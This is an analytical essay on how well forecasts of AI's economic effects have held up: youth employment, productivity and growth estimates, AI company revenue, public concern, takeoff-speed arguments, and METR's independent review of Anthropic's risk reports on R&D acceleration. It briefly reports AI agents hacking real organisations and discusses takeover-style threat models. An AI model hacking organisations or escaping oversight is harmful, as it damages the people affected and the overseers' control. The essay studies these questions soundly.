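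The part about entry-level jobs is harder to test because no official statistic counts them. A grader could use job advertisements asking for little experience, the number of recent graduates in office jobs, or young people's employment in particular occupations, and the result might depend on which measure they chose. Firms could also keep hiring beginners for jobs that had changed completely.

In May 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly told CNBC that the industry had misjudged AI's social and economic effects. This is a notable concession from someone in his position, but it included no number or date, so we can't tell from it whether any particular forecast was wrong.

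### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence for Amodei's side concerns young people. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses records of millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company. They sorted occupations by exposure, meaning how many of the tasks AI can do or speed up. From late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to people of the same age in the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In an update a year later, the researchers put the gap for young workers at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement.

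Their method rules out some other explanations. A firm that loses customers may hire fewer people of every kind, so they compared changes in exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firms. The pattern also held when they left out technology companies, which had hired too many people during the pandemic.

But part of a relative decline can come from growth in other jobs. If employment falls by 10 percent in exposed jobs and rises by 11 percent in the others, the relative decline is 19 percent, but only about half of it comes from losses. The comparison also can't rule out other causes that particularly affected young people in exposed occupations. Interest rates rose sharply during 2022, and advertisements for software jobs were falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

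Remote work is another possible cause. Most jobs that a language model can help with are done at a computer, so people can also do them from home, but beginners learn a lot from colleagues sitting nearby. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at one large company got more comments on their code when their team sat together, and that this mattered most for junior staff. A firm whose experienced employees work from home might reasonably decide that training beginners is no longer worthwhile, or it might hire someone abroad instead.

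Remote work would explain why young people suffer and older ones don't, which a simple account of AI replacing office workers does not. The timing fits less well, since remote work spread in 2020 and the decline began more than two years later, though the hiring boom of 2021 could have hidden the effect. The Stanford researchers also found the pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation. But this is only limited evidence, because few highly exposed jobs have to be done in person.

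Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger at Harvard came closer to observing AI use directly. They searched job advertisements from 285,000 American firms for roles dedicated to bringing generative AI into the business, and counted the firms that posted them as adopters. Six quarters after adoption, these firms employed 7.7 percent fewer junior staff than the trend at other firms implied, mostly because they had hired fewer. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that already plans to employ fewer junior staff may be more interested in it. In that case, the plan would explain both the adoption and the fall in junior employment.

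Other studies have found almost no effect on jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Workers who used AI said it saved them about 3 percent of their time. The study is unusually precise, but it covers only Denmark and the AI systems of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less than those of 2026.

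In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of jobs Americans held was changing only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet, and that the change had started before ChatGPT was released. Their measure would detect an upheaval across the whole economy but would probably miss a problem confined to people in their early twenties.

That may be why the studies seem to disagree. Suppose two million Americans aged 22 to 25 would hold the most exposed jobs if AI had no effect, and AI caused the entire 19 percent gap. About 380,000 jobs would be missing, or 0.2 percent of the roughly 160 million in the country. National employment figures change by that much in a few months for ordinary reasons. AI could therefore have made it much harder for young programmers to find a first job even though the labour market as a whole has hardly changed.

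These explanations lead to different predictions. If high interest rates or the aftermath of the hiring boom caused the gap, it should narrow when firms start hiring again. If remote work caused it, it should be smaller at firms that have brought people back to the office. If AI caused it, it should keep widening and eventually reach more experienced workers, as systems learn to do longer tasks with less supervision. The increase from 13 to 19 percent in a year fits AI better than a temporary slump, but what happens to older workers in exposed jobs will be stronger evidence.

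## How predictions about productivity, growth and revenue have turned out

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth are harder to score than forecasts about the number of radiologists, because nobody can count the output that AI has added to an economy. To score a forecast that AI will make the world 14 percent richer by 2030, we would have to know how rich the world would have been without it. Most of the well-known growth forecasts also run to 2030 or later, so for now we can only ask whether the economy is doing roughly what they imply. Revenue forecasts are much easier to score, because companies report their revenue and some of the forecasts have already come due.

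### The forecasts side by side

In 2017 the consultancy PwC predicted that AI would make world output up to 14 percent higher in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. A year later McKinsey predicted a gain of about $13 trillion by 2030, or roughly 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Both predictions came out before large language models were useful. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI would raise world output by 7 percent. MIT Sloan compares that figure and a later McKinsey estimate of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year with a much lower estimate from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add about 1 percent to US output over ten years.

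Most later forecasts fall between Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs. Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) bases its forecast on how earlier technological revolutions affected productivity. The OECD published a range in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) and raised the top of that range a year later in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, partly because it updated its estimates of how quickly firms would adopt AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's method to newer evidence and also gives a low figure.

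| Date | Forecaster | Predicted effect of AI | Horizon | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PwC | World output up to 14% higher | 2030 | Not due |
| 2018 | McKinsey | World growth about 1.2 points a year faster | 2030 | Not due; world growth no faster than in the 2010s |
| 2023 | Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity growth just under 1.5 points a year faster | Ten years from widespread adoption | Can't be scored, because the start date is open |
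| 2023 | McKinsey | $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year | None | Can't be scored |
| 2024 | Acemoglu | US total factor productivity at most 0.66% higher | Ten years | Not due; too small to detect |
| 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | Productivity growth 0.8 to 1.3 points a year faster | Ten years | Not due |
| 2024 | *Miracle or Myth?* | Labour productivity growth 0.4 to 0.9 points a year faster | Ten years | Not due |
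| 2025 | *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* | The same, 0.4 to 1.3 points in the most exposed countries | Ten years | Not due |
| 2025 | Penn Wharton Budget Model | US output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075 | 2035, 2075 | Not due |

The full range of forecasts is much wider. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, found forecasts of extra annual growth from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, and estimated that the gap between them would reach nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

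Some of these forecasts will be hard to check even after the forecast period ends. If productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for ordinary reasons, its ten-year average is uncertain by about 0.3 points (1/√10). Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points a year would stand out. Acemoglu's comes to less than 0.07 points a year, so although a boom could prove him wrong, normal growth couldn't show whether he was right or AI had no effect.

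### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu published his estimate in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), and it is the one that other economists most often argue with. It is a product of four numbers:

- AI can do or speed up 19.9 percent of the tasks in the economy, weighted by what people earn for doing them. This comes from a study that judged which tasks GPT-4 could help with.
- Within ten years, it will be worth using AI for 23 percent of those tasks.
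- AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of two experiments, one on professional writing (40 percent) and one on customer support (14 percent).
- Labour makes up about 53.5 percent of the cost of those tasks. The rest goes on things like buildings and equipment, which AI doesn't make cheaper.

Their product is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent. In an economy with $100 of costs, AI affects tasks that cost $4.60 and makes them 14.4 percent cheaper, which saves 66 cents. Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 0.66 percent. Output rises more, by about 1 percent, because firms also increase investment when production gets cheaper.

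Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high. The experiments covered tasks with a fairly clear right answer, and AI may help less with tasks that depend heavily on context. Allowing for this, he lowers his estimate to about 0.53 percent.

### Which factor the critics change

The 23 percent is the weakest of the four numbers. It comes from a study of when firms would save money by building computer vision systems to inspect things by camera. A bakery would have to pay for cameras and a custom model to check its ingredients this way, but it can get help with its letters to suppliers from a chatbot for a few dollars a month. The share of writing tasks worth automating may therefore be much higher than 23 percent.

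The 27 percent figure is also open to challenge, because the experiments behind it used AI systems from 2022 and 2023. The next table shows the results of changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time and then together.

| Inputs | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating | 2.9% | 0.29 points |
| AI saves 90% of labour cost instead of 27% | 2.2% | 0.22 points |
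| Both changes | 9.6% | 0.96 points |
| Both changes, and twice as many tasks exposed | 19% | 1.9 points |

No single change makes Acemoglu's estimate imply a boom, but two of them together raise it more than 14-fold. Anthropic reached its much higher number in roughly this way. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two calculations, shows that Anthropic started from nearly the same share of the economy (18 to 20 percent of wages) but assumed that Claude makes tasks nine to 12 times as fast, whereas the experiments Acemoglu used showed a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.6. Anthropic also dropped Acemoglu's 23 percent factor, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task have decided it is worth it. Saving 90 percent of the time on a fifth of all work gives 18 percent over ten years, or 1.8 points a year. That figure is for labour productivity, so it doesn't include Acemoglu's last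 factor. Anthropic then allowed for new bottlenecks and tasks that Claude fails at, which lowered its estimate to between 0.7 and 1.2 points a year.

Anthropic's estimates of time saved are more doubtful than its choice of tasks. Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and the conversations don't show how long users spent checking the answers afterwards. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the saving on the rest of the exposed work is probably smaller.

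Aghion and Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about as much as Acemoglu expects over ten years. The formula therefore doesn't always produce a low estimate.

In the formula, though, AI makes today's tasks cheaper but doesn't help anyone invent anything. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but sets aside the most important ones at the start, especially faster research. It argues that productivity growth could double merely because more fields of science came to rely on computing power. The omission matters most to people who expect AI to speed up research, and hardly matters to anyone who expects it to be a better office tool.

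### Forecasts that hold AI still

Acemoglu based his forecast for the decade up to 2034 on the tasks GPT-4 could help with in 2023 and the time that early chatbots saved. In effect, he forecast what would happen if firms gradually adopted the AI of 2023 and it never got much better. Many other economists forecast the same way, since exposure studies and experiments can only cover systems that already exist.

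Forecasts like this always end in a slowdown, because once firms have adopted AI for every task where it saves money, there are no further savings to make and growth returns to normal. In Penn Wharton's projection, AI eventually adds less than 0.04 percentage points to annual productivity growth. But if AI learns to do new tasks every year, adoption continues and the boost can last.

Economists have a reasonable defence for basing their estimates on existing systems. Firms take years to adopt a technology, so most of the effect over the next decade may well come from systems available early in the decade, and guessing at future systems would make the estimate less rigorous. This defence was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the systems have changed so much since GPT-4. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is best read as an estimate of what early chatbots could do for the economy, and it isn't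 directly comparable with forecasts of what AGI would do.

The economist Tom Cunningham, who has collected dozens of these forecasts, thinks the two sides largely agree on the economics and that most of their dispute is about whether very capable AI will arrive. If he is right, economists who assume rapid progress in AI should forecast very fast growth.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

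*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public forecast US growth, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030.

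The "rapid" scenario is extremely demanding. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, for the same price and just as reliably. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and writes books that could win a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
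|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are remarkably similar, and higher than most official ones. *AI's phony war?*, a newsletter article about the survey, notes that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect growth of less than 2 percent a year over the next decade, and that Goldman Sachs expects just over 2 percent. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would leave the economy about 2.5 percent larger after five years.

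The rapid columns are more surprising. By 2045, AI would have been better than people at most work for about 15 years, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent a year, and the experts as a whole expect around 4. Over 20 years, growth of 3.5 instead of 2.5 percent makes an economy about a fifth larger. Both forecasts are far below the 20 percent a year that Besiroglu means by explosive growth.

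Karger and colleagues disagree with Cunningham. They found that most of the variation in the long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would exist. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent, so they weren't expecting AI to stall.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. About 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the answers, so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate. Some AI experts had forecast much higher growth, which is the view other economists find hardest to accept. It is also difficult to imagine a world where machines do most things better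 than people, so someone who reads a page describing it and then forecasts 3.5 percent growth may have started from 2.5 percent and added what felt like a lot.

### Why the two sides don't persuade each other

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes two attempts by the Forecasting Research Institute to see whether long discussion would bring economists and AI researchers closer to agreement. In its 2022 tournament, the institute asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent. The two groups then read each other's arguments, with prizes for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' was still 25 percent, so the gap had grown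 from fivefold to tenfold.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge.

The sceptic in the magazine's 2023 debate about explosive growth, writing in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), thinks the arguments are weak. A recent economic model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti illustrates the problem. Under some assumptions, growth passes 20 percent a year and keeps rising, but a reader who finds those assumptions absurd will find the result absurd too. With other assumptions, growth continues as usual. In the version the essay cites, weak links hold growth back, so output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion is perhaps detectable after 2100.

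When arguments are weak, people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. Suppose one person gives explosive growth a 5 percent chance and another gives it 25 percent, and both hear an argument that is twice as likely to exist if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to about 10 percent and the second to 40. Both have reacted correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 30. Moving the first person to 50 percent would take evidence 19 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't, and no growth model provides that. Asterisk traces the starting beliefs to a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI. Economists have seen growth stay steady for a century despite many great inventions, while AI researchers have repeatedly seen supposed limits give way.

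This explanation fits the tournament fairly well but can't fully account for it. The superforecasters moved away from the experts after reading their case, which suggests that they found it weaker than they had expected, or that they followed each other.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so some economists look at market prices instead of asking people. Long-term interest rates are especially useful here. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and both push interest rates up. A standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

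r = ρ + γg

where g is the expected growth of people's consumption, ρ is how impatient they are and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 20 percent gives 21.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within the next few decades. Fear of a catastrophe should also raise rates, since people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. At the end of 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds still yielded only about 2.5 percent. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that long-term bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. One would expect yields to rise if each release had made investors think a boom was more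 likely.

But low yields are evidence only against the view that a boom is likely. Take a 30-year bond, the same values of ρ and γ, and a boom in which growth is 2 percent for ten years and then 20 percent for 20 years. If investors are sure there will be no boom, the bond should yield 3 percent. If they give the boom a 10 percent chance, it should yield about 3.3 percent, and at a 50 percent chance, about 5.2 percent. A small chance has little effect because the bond's payout is worth very little to its owner if everyone is rich by then, so the price depends mostly on the futures without a boom. Government borrowing or central bank policy could easily cause a difference of 0.3 points.

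The high share prices of AI companies are consistent with bond prices, because a few companies can make their owners very rich without growth changing much. To earn 5 percent a year on a company worth $1 trillion, investors need $50 billion in annual profit, which is under 0.2 percent of US output.

### What has happened to productivity so far

In October 2026 Todd said he had correctly forecast, among other things, that most of the economy would carry on as normal, and the Federal Reserve staff paper supports him. This is a fairly modest success, but the forecast is one of the few about growth whose target date has passed.

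Early in 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and took this as a sign that firms had reached the rising part of the J-curve. But this was an early estimate for a single year, and productivity growth often rises by a point or so for a year and then falls back. Acemoglu remains unconvinced. According to Fortune (2026), in August he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding and said AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting".

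Crediting AI with recent growth is ambiguous, because the growth could come from building AI or from using it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computer equipment and software made up about 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of the growth in output. Many readers took this to mean that AI was keeping the whole economy growing.

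The 92 percent figure is misleading because the United States imports many of the chips and servers. If a company buys $10 billion of imported chips, statisticians add $10 billion to investment and subtract $10 billion for imports, so output doesn't change. Only what Americans produce, such as the building and the electrical work, adds to output. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, concluded that after accounting for imports, AI investment added almost nothing to US growth in 2025.

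Investment also has to keep rising to add to growth. A company that spends $100 billion on data centres this year and the same amount next year contributes nothing to next year's growth. This spending doesn't show that AI makes anyone more productive, because the construction counts as output even if AI turns out to be useless.

The best estimates of how AI use affects productivity come from surveys. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran the survey behind the 2024 adoption figures, later estimated that generative AI was saving about 1.6 percent of all US working hours by August 2025. They calculated that it could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release. Multiplying that by Acemoglu's labour share gives roughly 0.7 percent, so on this evidence AI had already produced in three years the gain he expected in ten. The gain is also under half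 a percentage point a year, so small that it might not show up in national statistics.

The estimate depends on people knowing how much time AI saves them, and there is good reason to doubt that they do.

### More code, not many more programs

In early 2025 METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Economists whom METR consulted predicted 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

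Productivity forecasts are rarely tested within months, but researchers tested this one, and everyone got the direction wrong. The study covered few people, and all of them knew their code unusually well, which leaves less for AI to add. The tools have also improved a lot since then. When METR tried to repeat the experiment later in 2025, the results suggested a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. The finding about self-reports has held up better than the 19 percent figure, since better tools don't obviously make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

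Even a real increase in coding may do little for the people who use software. The MIT Sloan School's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Weak links could explain most of the first gap. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 77 percent of the original time, which allows 30 percent more releases. Programmers may also be producing a lot of extra code that isn't worth much. The missing downloads need another explanation, which may be that people have limited time to try new programs and that there was little demand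 for some of the extra releases. Measuring only activity would therefore have suggested a large effect on software, even though there was very little effect on downloads.

### Revenue rose faster than almost anyone expected

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue, by contrast, have been too low. AI Digest's respondents, who predicted several benchmark results well, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

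Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on an August 2024 number for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic were already at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Epoch AI's analyst thinks the low starting figure explains only some of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

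An outdated revenue figure and an underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the median forecast's error. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, from $4.7 billion to $16 billion. The same growth from the more current figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and the underestimate of growth lowered it by a further factor of 1.4. A better table of current revenue would have removed nearly half of the error, and that is much easier to fix than predictions of growth.

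Other forecasts of revenue were also too low:

| Forecast | Predicted annualised revenue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's respondents, three companies, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, largest AI company, September 2026 | $38bn | About $65bn, at Anthropic |
| Todd, leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225bn | Not due; he thinks it may be too high |

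*AI 2027* is in this table even though critics attacked it for expecting too much. Its error looks smaller when measured in time than in dollars. Revenue at the leading companies more than tripled in the first seven months of 2026, doubling about every four months. At that rate, going from $38 billion to $65 billion takes about three months. The scenario was therefore about three months too slow on revenue, but it predicted much faster progress on software benchmarks than occurred.

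Todd's forecast of $225 billion would require revenue to keep doubling roughly every four months until December. That is close to the recent pace, so the forecast is less extreme than it looks, though revenue can't keep growing that fast for long.

Epoch AI thinks the revenue figures count against Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become useful more slowly than they become impressive. Unlike benchmark scores, revenue shows that customers value AI enough to pay for it. But some of those customers are experimenting, and McKinsey's survey suggests that firms may be paying for agents that haven't yet affected their profits. Renewals would therefore be better evidence of usefulness than first purchases.

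### Why national output hardly moves

US output is roughly $32 trillion a year. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of that, and the increase since the end of 2025 is about 0.2 percent. The fastest-growing large companies could therefore double their revenue several times before their sales alone made much difference to the US growth rate.

Annualised revenue also overstates what a fast-growing company has earned. If revenue doubles every four months, sales over the past year come to only about 42 percent of the latest annualised figure. Output statistics count those sales rather than the annualised figure.

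Revenue also isn't the same as output. Suppose a law firm sells $1 million of services a year and starts paying an AI company $50,000 a year. If the firm produces no more than before, its contribution to national output falls by $50,000, because statisticians subtract what a business buys from other businesses. The AI company's contribution rises by up to the same amount, and the total doesn't change. If AI lets the firm do $200,000 more work with the same staff, output rises by $200,000. So $100 billion of AI sales to businesses could mean no extra output or several times $100 billion of it, depending on how customers use the product.

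For example, if customers gained three dollars of output for every dollar they spent, and all of them were American, the $70 billion increase in revenue would raise US output by about 0.7 percent. Economists might notice that, though they would struggle to distinguish it from an ordinary good year. If customers gained only one dollar of output per dollar spent, the increase would be about 0.2 percent, too small to distinguish from normal variation.

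If revenue keeps growing at its recent pace, the gap between revenue and output can't stay this wide. Starting from $100 billion and doubling every four months, revenue would pass 1 percent of US output in about seven months and 10 percent in 20 months. If it doubled once a year, reaching 10 percent would take five years. To pay that much, customers would have to produce much more or spend much less on other things, including wages, and either change would show clearly in the national accounts.

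## Whether people would notice the signs in time

If AI sales reached a tenth of US output, everyone would know that something had changed. Anyone who wanted to prepare would need to know earlier, from evidence that was public and persuasive. Accurate forecasts don't guarantee that people will know in time, because they can ignore a forecast until they see something that convinces them.

### Smoke without an alarm

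Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that no such convincing event would come. His essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored it, 10 percent did. In groups of three real students, somebody reported it 38 percent of the time. If each student had been as likely to act as when alone, the figure would have been about 98 percent (1 − 0.25³).

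Yudkowsky thinks people in groups don't want to look panicky, so each waits for the others to act. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected plenty of signs before AGI, but nothing that would make it socially acceptable to say that AGI was close.

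He also doubted that experts would provide a warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for 50 years, but the two of them flew in 1903. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years, and they had trouble answering. Someone who is sure that AGI is far away but can't say what would come before it has no particular reason to change their mind on any given day.

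Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, replied in "Beyond fire alarms" (2021). She doubted that fire alarms work mainly by sparing people embarrassment, and argued that people usually come to worry about large risks without any single event that serves as an alarm. In her account, evidence accumulates, a few people speak up, and the worry gradually becomes respectable.

Smoking fits her account well. In 1954, 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. The figure was 71 percent by 1969 and over 90 percent by 1990. But this also shows how slowly public opinion can change. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold while the public changed its mind, even if that took only two years.

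The events of 2026 support both of them to some extent. After several incidents in which AI agents hacked real organisations, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Few people in 2017 would have expected competing AI companies to support a slowdown, so concern clearly grew. But the people with the most power over AI all knew about the same incidents and still disagreed about what to do, as Yudkowsky predicted.

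### "Slow takeoff" would be visible early

In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave a reason to expect more warning. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year; at the usual 3 percent or so, it takes about 23 years.

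The name "slow takeoff" is misleading, because this would be by far the fastest growth in history. It is slow only compared with the alternative, in which the economy looks normal until one project suddenly builds an overwhelmingly capable system. Christiano argues that before anyone can build AI that doubles output in a year, many people will be able to build AI that is somewhat worse but still extremely valuable, and they will use it. The large effects therefore start sooner in a slow takeoff. Suppose AI able to double output in a year arrives in 2035 either way. If output keeps growing at 3 percent a year until then, it will be 13 percent higher in 2035 than in 2031. In a slow takeoff, it could be 100 percent higher.

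It also means people would notice the signs. World output hasn't grown by 10 percent in any year since 1960, so a single year of 19 percent growth would be unmistakable. But the warning might still be short. Output would also double in four years if it grew by 5, 10, 20 and 45 percent in successive years, and someone waiting for a clear record wouldn't see one until the end of the second year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, objected in 2020 that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. People might lose the ability to change the outcome before growth speeds up. Firms could take years to adopt AI that is already very capable, as the history of electricity suggests. A company might also gain more by using its best system for its own research than by selling it, so little of the system's value would show up in output. Christiano's argument depends on valuable AI being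 widely used.

I think this objection is right about output but doesn't refute Christiano's broader point. Even if output lags, weaker systems still come before stronger ones, and people can test them. Expecting smooth progress didn't keep Christiano from being surprised, though. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which both he and Yudkowsky had thought unlikely. In late 2021, Christiano gave it about an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent.

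### What the public has noticed

Many Americans are worried about AI but rarely rank it among their main concerns. The Pew Research Center found that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, so AI competes with prices, immigration and the government.

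AI Digest's respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. They overestimated public concern even though largely the same people had underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

In a typical poll of 1,000 people, 0.6 percent is six people. With sampling error, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 percent, so chance alone doesn't explain why the forecast of 2 percent was too high. It is unclear whether the hacking incidents and the calls for a slowdown changed the figure in 2026. A rise to 1 percent would mean four more people, which could easily be chance. A lasting rise to 2 percent would be good evidence that these events had reached people who don't follow AI.

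In the scenario *AI 2027*, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the top problem by October 2027, about 33 times the 2025 share. Public opinion can change that quickly, as it did when Covid reached people's own towns in March 2020. But by then the harm had already begun, and hospitals were filling up.

### The evidence inside the companies

Even people who follow AI closely can react only to what they are allowed to see, and AI companies see their own systems months before anyone else. Anthropic has shared more evidence about its systems than most of these companies, so its record in 2026 is a good test of how much outsiders can learn.

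In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because other evidence suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any key field. It asked Anthropic for more leading indicators, meaning measurements that would change before full automation.

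In the public version of its next risk report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a speed-up of more than two plausible, though it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

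The public sentence was therefore defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

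### What METR found at Anthropic

METR tried to answer the question properly in its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is the public version of a report of about 100 pages. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR researchers 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and examined benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, but didn't test the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

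Most of the team accepted the estimate that the pace had doubled from its baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is the graph of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gave the factor of 1.9 and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well.

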